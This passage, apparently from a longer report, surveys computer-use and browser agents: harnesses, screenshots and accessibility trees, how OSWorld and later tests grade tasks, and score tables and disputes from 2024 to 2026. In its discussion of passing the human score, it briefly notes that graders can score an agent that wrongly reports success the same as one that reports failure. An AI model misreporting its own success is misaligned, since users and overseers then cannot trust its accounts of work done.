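# Computer-use and browser agents: their progress since 2024 and their remaining brittleness

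## How computer-use agents work and how they are tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer through the computer's own interface. It receives screenshots, controls the mouse and keyboard, and often runs terminal commands. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. Both use the kind of large language model that powers chatbots, in versions that accept images as well as text. Developers used to build special tools to suit the model. *Developing a computer use model*, published in October 2024 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, described a model that instead uses the software people already have. Such a model can in principle operate any program that appears on a screen.

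### One task, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide for its GPT models contains about the smallest complete example of a computer-use agent. A web page shows a text box labelled "Name", a button labelled "Create badge" and an empty line for the result. A program around the model sends it an instruction to create a visitor badge for a person called Mira, along with the operations it may use: read the page, type, click. In a typical run, the model first requests the page's contents, and the program returns the text and the two controls, each with a short reference name. The model then sends requests to type "Mira" in the box and click the button. The program performs both actions, and the page displays "Badge ready: Mira". The model ends the run by replying in plain text instead of requesting another action. Ordinary code then checks the displayed result against the expected one, so the test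 does not rely on the model's own report of success.

Larger tasks repeat the same cycle. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes each step as choosing an action *a* based on the user's goal *g*, the current observation *o* and any memory *m* kept from earlier steps. The action changes the machine's state, the model receives a new observation, and the cycle starts again. Before choosing an action, the model usually writes out some reasoning, for instance that the name field is still empty and needs a click first.

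The harness is the program around the model that sends it screenshots, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The model outputs a request such as "left click at 640, 60", and the harness moves the pointer. A published score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) uses a popular open-source harness that can operate any graphical program, regardless of how it was built. The leaderboard for *OSWorld*, the best-known desktop test, separates generalist models, which can also chat and write code, from specialist models trained for computer use. A third category covers frameworks that combine several models, commonly one that plans and another that finds where to click.

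### What the model receives

The simplest observation is a screenshot of the whole display. Any program with a window can be captured this way, but the model has to work out which pixels make up a button. An accessibility tree, originally meant for screen readers and similar aids, removes much of that work. It is a structured list of interface elements that gives each one's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy. For a web page, the harness can also provide the DOM (document object model), the code from which the browser draws the page. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test aimed at business software, makes both the DOM and screenshots available. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes another format, Set-of-Marks, which puts numbered labels over the clickable parts of a screenshot so that the model can give a number instead of a position.

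Structured text can include off-screen elements, which a screenshot can't. But accessibility trees in real applications are often incomplete, noisy, out of date or misleading, according to *Tactile* (2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Browser use tool*, says the tree often has no useful entries for content such as interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video and remote desktops. The tree can also be too large. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a raw desktop tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and had to filter it heavily. In their trials, adding the tree to the screenshot more than doubled GPT-4V's score but lowered Gemini Pro's.

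None of these formats shows the agent the machine's full state. A screenshot of a text editor does not reveal whether the file on disk matches the text on display, what the clipboard holds, or what lies further down the page. Xie and colleagues model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes the machine's state and the agent observes only part of that state. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) mentions dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's picture, so the model appears to fail at choosing an item that it cannot see. Screenshots can also miss brief events, such as a notification that appears and vanishes between two captures. Anthropic compared its 2024 model's view to a flipbook for this reason.

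### What it can do, and where it clicks

Xie and colleagues let agents perform every ordinary mouse and keyboard action, written as short lines of Python, and added the special actions WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, the last for a task the agent judges impossible. *UI-CUBE* uses eight basic operations. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current guide for desktop work, lists 17, including a zoom that returns part of the screen at full resolution. Many set-ups add a command line, which shortens some tasks. Renaming a file in a file manager means selecting it, opening the name for editing, typing, pressing Enter and checking the result, whereas a terminal needs one command.

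Grounding means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right location on the screen. The 2024 Claude model did this by counting pixels, a skill that Anthropic had to train specifically. Grounding also depends on the harness, because models accept images only up to a certain size. Suppose the real screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and the harness shrinks each screenshot to 1280 by 720. If the model answers (600, 300), the harness must multiply both numbers by 1.5 and click at (900, 450). If it doesn't, the click lands too far up and to the left, and the harness's error looks like the model's. Shrinking also removes detail. By Anthropic's figures, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to roughly 5 pixels.

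With element references, the model doesn't need coordinates. It specifies a click on "ref_3", and the harness looks up which button that is. The reference still works after a layout shift that would make a pixel position wrong, but it stops working when the browser goes to another page or the page's structure changes substantially.

### Step budgets, batches and memory

An agent may never declare itself finished, so the harness limits the number of steps it can take on a task. This limit is called the step budget. Xie and colleagues set it at 15, which they considered enough for most of their tasks, while the usability study allowed 50. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a separate test of 108 long workflows, allows up to 500.

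Early agents took one action per step and then looked at the screen again. Newer ones can batch several actions into one step. In Anthropic's example, the agent clicks a search box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a new screenshot. The harness runs the actions in order, stops if one cannot run, for example because its coordinates fall outside the display, and reports the rest as not executed. A click that lands on the wrong box does not count as a failure, so the text goes into whatever that click selected. Batching saves time, but the agent acts on an older screenshot. Batching also makes step budgets hard to compare. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps with batching, and about 190 actions in about 190 steps without it.

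Agents also have limited memory. One screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens by Anthropic's estimate, so a long run soon accumulates more images than a harness can practically resend. Xie and colleagues kept the last three observations and actions. The usability study kept five screenshots and a written record of the session. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and clearing older ones every 25 turns, except with its newest models, for which its servers can do the clearing. A model may therefore lose an invoice number that was on screen forty steps ago unless it wrote the number down.

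### How a test runs

OSWorld, introduced by Xie and colleagues, tests agents on 369 short tasks on a real desktop. Students unfamiliar with the software took a median of about 112 seconds per task. The maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, which keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting the real one. The test software restores the virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state, then downloads the files the task needs and opens the right programs. Many tasks deliberately begin in the middle of someone's work, with documents already open. The agent acts until it issues DONE or FAIL or reaches its step limit.

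A program grades each task. If necessary, it first saves open files or brings a window to the front. One function then extracts the evidence from the machine, such as a finished spreadsheet, and another checks it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the checker reads the browser's stored cookies and looks for any that remain. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 such evaluation functions. They also included 30 impossible tasks, on which an agent scores only by answering FAIL. WebArena, an earlier test for browser agents, works similarly. Depending on the task, it checks the agent's answer, the page where the agent finished or the state of the website (*Work Agents*, 2026).

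Checking the result lets the agent complete the task in its own way. Some older tests compared its steps with one recorded demonstration and marked correct alternatives as wrong. But a checker covers only what its author thought to check. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a script that checks only the waypoints would accept a driving route. Rigid scripts can also reject a good answer over harmless formatting differences. *OSWorld*, a review of the earlier OSWorld test by the research group Epoch AI, found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, including wrong answer keys and instructions too ambiguous to grade fairly. For judgments that no script can make, such as whether an email suits the occasion, *OSWorld 2.0* uses a language model with a checklist. These judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

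### Counting success

In a hypothetical task, an agent files an expense claim and is graded on ten equally weighted checkpoints. It enters the wrong amount but meets the other nine checkpoints, which include choosing the right form and attaching the receipts. Its partial score, the weighted share of checkpoints met, is 90%. Its binary completion score is zero because that measure requires every checkpoint. If the amount carried three times the weight of each other checkpoint, the partial score would drop to 75% and binary completion would still be zero.

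Averaged over many tasks, the two measures can rank agents in opposite order. An agent that makes one such slip on every task scores 90% partial and 0% binary, while one that completes half its tasks perfectly and makes no progress on the others scores 50% on both. The second agent is arguably more useful for expense claims, where a wrong amount may be worse than no claim, and the first for rough drafts that a person will revise anyway.

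Binary completion rates also fall quickly as requirements accumulate, so an agent can have a low completion rate even if it usually meets each requirement. If an agent met each checkpoint with 95% probability, independently of the others, it would complete about 60% of tasks with ten checkpoints (0.95 to the power 10) and about 25% of tasks with 27, which is close to the average number in *OSWorld 2.0*. This calculation is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, and one early mistake can spoil several later checkpoints.

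Success rates also depend on how many attempts are counted. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent try succeeds at least once in three tries 94% of the time and succeeds in all three only 22% of the time. If it instead always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, both figures are 60%. Comparing the success rate on one attempt with the rate within three can therefore suggest whether failures are accidents or gaps in ability. Greyling's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Computer Use Agent* reports that GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 95% on the first attempt and 100% within three on property-tax websites, which suggests accidents. Counting any success in three is generous, though, because in practice someone has to notice that the first attempt failed, and restoring a snapshot can't undo a payment sent to the wrong account.

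### The dispute over what the scores mean

Scores on OSWorld's short tasks rose from about 12% in 2024 to above 80% in 2026, but people who study these agents disagree about what the rise measures. Some think agents have acquired a robust skill that carries over to unfamiliar software. Anthropic reported an early sign of this in 2024, when training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, generalised faster than its researchers had expected and the model retried tasks after hitting obstacles. Others think the competence is shallow and holds mainly for short tasks in tidy conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that high accuracy on short tests overstates real progress, and the best agent in its trials finished only about a fifth of the long workflows. Epoch AI points out that where instructions are ambiguous, a model can also raise its score by getting better at guessing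 what the task's author meant, without getting better at using a computer. If the skill is robust, an agent should cope when a pop-up covers the button it needs and should notice and fix most of its own mistakes, whereas an agent with shallow skill should do well only until something unexpected appears on the screen.

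## Scores on short desktop tasks from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld and its repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, share one figure for human performance, 72.36%, which dates from the original study of 2024.

### The tasks and the people who tried them

Many OSWorld tasks resemble something a person might look up on a help forum. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the maintainers' announcement of the repaired version, mentions one task that asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document and another that involves joining two data files. Nine computer science students on Xie and colleagues' team spent about 1,800 hours collecting tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, preparing the files and writing the checkers. Of the 369 tasks, 84 came from earlier tests. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and mostly use free programs such as the LibreOffice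 office suite, the GIMP image editor, the Thunderbird mail program and the VS Code programming editor. In total, 101 tasks span several programs, and the rest stay within one.

In the first trials, GPT-4 reading an accessibility tree scored highest, at 12.24%. Models that saw only screenshots, as nearly all the leading entries do now, scored no higher than 5.8%. Xie and colleagues attributed most failures to poor grounding and a lack of knowledge about how the programs work. GPT-4 completed about 27% of the tasks in GIMP and VS Code but only 3% of those that spanned several programs.

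OSWorld's human score comes from college students majoring in computer science, who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), and their success rate ranged only from 70.5% to 75% across task types. Their median time was just under two minutes, though many tasks took them 15 minutes or longer. On 100 tasks from the browser test WebArena, people working under the same conditions scored 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. This suggests that OSWorld was harder for them, perhaps partly because the software was unfamiliar.

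### The record from 12% to 90%

Anyone can run OSWorld and publish a score. According to Xie and colleagues on the project's website, the official leaderboard accepts a score only if the maintainers run the agent themselves or a trusted institution shares its monitoring data and records of the runs. The official results in the table below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard from 7 August 2026. The developers' own results come from Steel.dev's tracker. R&D World (2026), working from Anthropic's technical documents, gives the same figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 in June.

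| Date | System | Score | Test version | Step budget | Who ran or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 12.24% | OSWorld | 15 | Xie and colleagues |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 38.1% | OSWorld | Not listed | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | OSWorld-Verified | 50 | Maintainers |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 (framework) | 60.8% | OSWorld-Verified | 150 | Maintainers |
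| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 (framework, ten attempts) | 72.6% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Maintainers |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | OSWorld-Verified | Not listed | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | OSWorld-Verified | Not listed | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Holo3 (specialist model) | 80.4% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Maintainers |
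| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent (framework) | 90.2% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Maintainers |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified | 100 | Maintainers |
| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | OSWorld-Verified | Not listed | Xiaomi |

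Anthropic released its first computer-use model in October 2024, before the repaired test existed, and the official leaderboard does not list that model. The earliest Claude model listed is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored 35.8% at 50 steps. Steel.dev ranks Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, at 32.6% for 50 steps, and notes that OpenAI's launch page gave 38.1% under a different step budget. When the maintainers tested OpenAI's related "computer-use-preview" model in July 2025, it scored 31.3% at 50 steps and slightly less at 100.

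By the summer of 2025, frameworks were well ahead of single models. XLANG Lab reported scores of 45 to 61% for frameworks, 35 to 44% for generalist models and 25 to 40% for specialist models. Single models closed much of that gap during the autumn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in the maintainers' October test, close to Anthropic's own figure, and Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

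Which system first passed the human score of 72.36% depends on whether unofficial results count. The AGI Company reported 76.3% for its OSAgent in October 2025, after training it partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines, but the official leaderboard does not list that result. Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, achieved the first official score above the human one in December 2025. It beat the students by 0.24 percentage points, less than the value of one task, after making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. A version that used Claude Opus 4.5 and made one attempt per task averaged 66.0% over five runs. The students' score did not come from choosing among repeated attempts, so the December result is weak evidence that the agent outperformed people.

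In February 2026, a Lenovo framework built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74.5%, the first official score above the human figure that did not rely on repeated attempts. The same month, Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. Single models passed the human figure on the official leaderboard in April, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4%.

A packaged agent from the Chinese company Intelligence Indeed scored the 90.2% in the table. The product wraps a model in the company's own harness and can write code as well as click. The result is dated 25 July on the leaderboard, and press coverage followed in August. 赵 (2026), in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*, broke the score down by type of task for a Hangzhou news site. The agent completed all 24 operating-system tasks and 24 of 26 image-editing tasks, and earned 78.81 points on the 93 tasks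 that span several programs. If each task is worth one point, that last result is about 85%. No system exceeded 8% on this type of task in the first trials. The company's founder, Sun Linjun, credits the harness more than the model.

### How far the scores can be compared

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score has varied by more than nine points with no change to the model. It scores 72.1% on the official leaderboard, just below the students. Anthropic later measured 78.5% with a revised harness, and the company Pointer reached 81.5% with its own agent built around the model. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Sonnet 4.6 and Google's model at 78.4% each. Google's model would have led by six points if the article had used the official score for Sonnet 4.6.

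Differences in step limits especially complicate comparisons with 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, the limit in the first trials, and 62.9% with 100. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model without special training for computer use, went from 9.1% to 23.0% with the same increase in steps. Letting agents work longer therefore explains part of the headline rise, but most of the rise had other causes, at least up to the autumn of 2025. With screenshots alone and 15 steps, the best model in the original study of April 2024 scored 5.8%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% about eighteen months later. The repairs to the test probably account for some of that sevenfold increase, but hardly all of it.

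Developers may also leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and often fail to load properly. The maintainers accept scores on either 369 or 361 tasks. The choice can shift a score by about two points at most, enough to reorder systems near the top.

Small gaps between systems mean little because most official entries come from a single run. Holo3 had two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Anthropic's 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 is an average of five runs, and the official 86.0% comes from one, so the two figures are about as close as could be expected.

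### What passing the human figure means

An agent that scores 85% completes more of these short tasks than computer science students who are new to the software, who succeeded in nearly three-quarters of their attempts. The comparison is fair, but it applies only to that group. The best agents of 2026 score well above the students, whereas agents in 2024 were failing at tasks that the students could usually complete.

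The 72% score describes capable beginners, though it is easy to misread as the limit of what people can do. The study includes no scores for experts, and someone who edits images in GIMP every week would presumably beat a student opening it for the first time. The students were also not typical office workers, since computer science majors are probably quicker than most people to find their way around an unfamiliar program.

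The human figure also predates the current version of the test. XLANG Lab's team worked through about 300 reported problems in 2025 but kept the figure from the original study. Some of the fixes would have helped people too. In the line-spacing task, for example, a person can reasonably change the empty line between the two paragraphs or leave it alone, and the maintainers now want both answers to count. They had also classed a change to VS Code's background as impossible, although an extension could do it, so a student who solved the task with the extension would presumably have been marked wrong.

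Only a new trial with people could show how much this matters. If the repairs had let the students complete a third of the tasks they failed, their score would be about 82%, and the first official result above it would date from May 2026 instead of December 2025. Claude Fable 5 and the Intelligence Indeed agent would still be ahead. It is therefore much less certain when agents overtook the students than that they did.

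Sun calls the 90% mark the line between experimental agents and ones that industry can depend on. OSWorld gives little support for that claim. If failures were independent, an agent with a success rate of 90.2% would complete ten such tasks in a row about 36% of the time. The students would do so about 4% of the time, so outscoring them is a low standard for dependable office work. The harm from a failure also depends on whether anyone notices it, but OSWorld gives the same score to an agent that stops and reports that it can't complete a feasible task as to one that wrongly reports success.

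Task length also limits the comparison. According to Steel.dev, an agent makes about 30 tool calls on an OSWorld task and roughly 318 on an OSWorld 2.0 workflow. Outscoring the students on the short tasks therefore doesn't show whether an agent can keep track of a longer job.

### Whether developers still report the test

Leading American developers have largely moved from the original OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0, which the OSWorld team released on 26 June 2026 and now directs visitors to. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes results on the newer test. Anthropic did the same for Claude Fable 5.1, according to a benchmark summary by the software company Vellum. The two tests use different scales, so a lower score on OSWorld 2.0 does not show that a newer model has become worse at using a computer.

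Other developers still reported OSWorld-Verified scores in late summer. Alibaba announced 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, slightly above Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5. Xiaomi followed on 22 September with 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model that anyone can download. That was about four points below the best single-model score. In the first trials of the test, the best system had failed seven tasks out of eight.

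The table stops before the newest releases. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and described improvements in vision, coding and reasoning in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use. Neither description can be converted into a score on the 2024 scale, and Google's Gemini 4 also lacks a comparable score. Even if they were tested, these models would have little room to show improvement on the short tasks, because the best entries already score between 86% and 90%.

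## The case that agents have gained real, general skill

When OpenAI introduced its first computer-use agent in January 2025, it stressed that one model used the same screen, mouse and keyboard for every task. The agent scored 87% on WebVoyager, a test on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps, but only 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the world's best computer-use model, and says it can install and test software and troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen. Some outside observers partly agree. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from one test of paid remote work that Anthropic's newest model can do important tasks that were previously impossible, though he finds only small gains on several other tests. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of reasoning tests, describes Astra in *OpenAI's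 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call it human-level general intelligence.

Those who think agents have gained general skill point to the breadth of the gains. A rising score on one test might only mean that a developer trained for that test, but this makes it harder to explain rising scores on many different kinds of tests built by separate groups. Agents also score well on new tests within months, which leaves developers little time to prepare for each one. Agents are meanwhile getting faster and cheaper, so they can't be scoring higher merely by working longer. Proponents conclude that the most likely common cause is an improvement in general skill. The strength of this inference depends on how independent the tests are of one another and of the developers.

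### What the tests involve

The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the figures come from OpenAI's announcement. The completion rates for Agents' Last Exam come from *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize.

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
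| ScreenSpot-Pro | Screen elements located correctly | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| AutomationBench | Workflows that pass every check | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial score | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks completed in full | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Efficiency compared with people | 7.8% | 62.7% |

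*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding alone. The model gets a full-screen image of a program such as Photoshop or AutoCAD, with an instruction that matches exactly one element, and must give that element's position. The 1,581 problems were collected from people with at least five years' experience of the software. The targets cover 0.07% of the image on average, which would be a square about 38 pixels wide on a 1920 by 1080 display.

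The best model in the first trials located 18.9% of the targets. Li and colleagues raised this to 48.1% without further training by having GPT-4o narrow the search to smaller parts of the screen, so much of the early difficulty came from the size of the image. Astra now locates about 93% of the targets and Sol about 77%. This is a large gain in a skill whose absence explained many failures in 2024, but the test involves no sequence of actions, so it doesn't measure whether a model knows when to press the button it has found.

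*AutomationBench* tests agents that work through APIs, which let programs exchange data directly, instead of through a screen. OpenAI lists the result under professional work instead of computer use. Shepard and Salimans (2026) built the test at Zapier, a company that connects business applications. The agent searches descriptions of about 500 operations in 47 simulated applications and calls the ones it needs. A program then checks the resulting data, regardless of what the agent says it did.

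Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes an example task in which the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three similar names, and one spreadsheet holds both an old and a new exchange rate. The rule for choosing the team is in an email that the request does not identify. The agent must also find an urgent support case on the parent company's account, because the rule requires a second notice in that case. Three of the six checks confirm that no notice went to the wrong team.

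Claude Opus 4.7 led the first results in April 2026 with 9.9%. Astra reached 41.4% five months later, and by December the leading model in each of Zapier's six business areas scored between 43% and 68%. The first scores were low partly because Shepard and Salimans deliberately hardened tasks that the models of the time found too easy. Newer models may score higher simply because they have different weak spots.

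The April results also fit poorly with the idea of one general skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus completed. If the models had about the same level of one skill, they should mostly have completed the same easier tasks. But with scores this low, small differences between the models could decide which tasks each one happened to pass.

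*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary professional work on a computer. Its tasks come from projects that specialists had already finished, many of which had taken them days or weeks. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Most tasks combine desktop programs with a command line. The agent works in a virtual machine, and a program compares its output with a reference solution that the agent cannot see.

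OpenAI announced a score of 59.3% for Astra on this test without mentioning that the figure includes partial credit. Astra completed 34.2% of the tasks in full. It led the other models in OpenAI's comparison, but Claude Opus 5.5 has since passed it on the same tasks, completing 38.2% in full and scoring 63.2% with partial credit. Astra and Sol differ by only about five full completions out of 147 tasks.

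The newer version of the test separates the two models more clearly. Astra completed 42.6% of its 122 public tasks and Sol 30.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Astra scored 34.2% on the earlier version, but the increase doesn't measure progress because it reflects a change of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads the newer version with 47.5%.

Results on the hardest tasks are better evidence of improvement. In June, Sun and colleagues found that the systems they tried completed, on average, less than 1% of these tasks. Astra later completed 10.5% and Opus 5.5 completed 15.8%. Agents still fail most of this specialist work, but they can do some of it, which was almost entirely beyond them a few months earlier.

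### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, then use that knowledge in later levels. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline, which ARC Prize set by testing about 500 members of the public. The games give evidence about whether an agent can work out a program it has never seen, but not about whether it can read a screenshot or click a small button, because the model receives each frame as text.

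Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's memory features. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. In this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

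OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in late July, several weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its products and considers testing with them fairer. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage without them, and it now reports results with and without them.

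The 37-point difference between Astra's scores in the two harnesses weakens the claim that Astra alone has almost mastered these games. It also undermines the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, made this comparison even though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That eightfold gain is better evidence that the model itself improved.

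The higher score may be more informative for anyone deciding whether to use an agent, because a deployed agent would normally keep its memory. With OpenAI's features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is a striking result for an unfamiliar environment, but each game has fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize warns that the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

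### Faster and cheaper work

OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for Sol, and earns a higher partial score. The times are simulated and cover only the tasks that work offline. Some of the speed that users see comes from a separate update to OpenAI's harness.

The same two models show the opposite pattern on Agents' Last Exam, so the best model is not always the quicker or cheaper one. Astra's run took 146 hours and cost an estimated $1,100, while Sol's took 95 hours and cost $772.

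The price of a given level of performance has fallen much more consistently. GPT-5.5 completed 26.6% of those tasks at an estimated cost of $602, while GPT-6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, completed 25% for $21.

Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) gives similar evidence from a small specialist model with 27 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The model, released in August, earned a partial score of 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 at $1.46 per task, compared with 62.7% for Sol and 66.1% for Claude Fable 5. Yutori charges one-twentieth of Astra's price for input and about one-twelfth for output.

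Navigator n2 needs long runs to do this well. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows it slightly behind GPT-5.5 with a limit of 150 steps (45.5% against 46.7%) and far ahead with a limit of 300 (62.0% against 49.5%). The extra steps are affordable because each one costs little. But $1.46 is the price per attempt, and a partial score does not show how many attempts finished the task.

Yutori's earlier models specialised in browsers, but its new model, n2, also works on Linux, macOS and Windows desktops. Yutori reports that n2 scored 83.1% on a set of Mac tasks covering 25 applications. Competence this broad evidently doesn't require one of the largest models. But Yutori trained n2 specifically for computer use, so its results are weaker evidence on whether the skill arises from general ability.

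### What forecasters expected

The best OSWorld score rose more in 2025 than the median forecaster predicted. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, when the best score was 24.5%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. The actual score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

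Agent S3 reached that score with repeated attempts. Leading systems scored about 66% with one attempt, so the survey's median was too low by either measure. A much smaller group with six more months of information forecast more accurately. In June 2025, the 11 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024) had a median of 72.3%.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, more ambitiously forecast that agents would reach 65% in mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) used that number to argue that progress was slower than the scenario had assumed. By the autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that a new record had comfortably beaten the forecast, though about a month late. But *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own team at the AI Futures Project, put progress across all its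 numerical measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

Computer-use scores rose faster than most survey respondents expected and a little later than one of the boldest forecasts predicted. This counts against the suspicion that developers made ordinary progress look impressive afterwards. It doesn't show whether the scores measure a general skill, because a forecaster could predict them correctly while expecting developers to train for the test.

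### Who chooses the tests and settings

The most serious objection to the argument from breadth is that developers decide which results to publish. A model that improved on six tests and got worse on six others could look generally better if its developer published only the gains. Developers also choose the test settings. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which a customer using one fixed level may not get. Willison, an independent software developer, describes the results in the launch announcement as self-reported.

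Which model can claim to be the best at computer use depends partly on which version of OSWorld 2.0 one accepts. OpenAI's comparison puts Astra first with 72.6% and leaves Claude Fable 5.1's score blank, while Yutori's leaderboard lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. OpenAI says it omitted the score because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading, which is a reasonable ground for leaving it out.

Defenders can reply that outsiders have found gains too. ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra on games that are not fully public, and Zapier scores models on more than 600 private tasks. Outside checks can also raise a developer's score. After Yutori (2026) reported 94.5% for an earlier browser agent on a set of live-website tasks, a university group and a data-labelling company evaluated the runs and put the score at 97.3%.

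This reply works better against the charge that progress was invented than against the charge that the evidence about computer use is selective. ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench give developers the least control over the tasks, but neither requires an agent to operate a screen. ScreenSpot-Pro does use screenshots, but OpenAI supplied Astra's score. Agents' Last Exam has hidden solutions and uses real desktop programs, but an agent can do part of the work through a command line. The outside evidence is therefore stronger for better reasoning and planning than for better handling of graphical interfaces.

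## The case that the skill is shallow, and the case that ability goes unused

Even if all of these scores are accurate, agents may not have a general skill. An agent might press the right button because it has inferred what the button does, or because nearly every similar button in its training looked the same and sat in the same place. Its score would be the same either way until someone redesigned the program's interface.

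### What shallow competence means

An agent's skill is shallow if it disappears when familiar conditions change in ways that do not alter the task. Suppose an agent can export a document as a PDF, but fails when the export command moves to a neighbouring menu, the program switches to a dark colour scheme, or a notice appears that one click would close. Its skill is shallow in that respect, because the goal is the same and all the necessary information is still available. Asking for a password-protected PDF does change the task, so a failure there would show only that the skill has limits.

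*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing an agent's success rate under a change by its normal success rate and capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, and one that drops from 80% to 20% scores 0.25. The changes include renamed data fields, different date formats and reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

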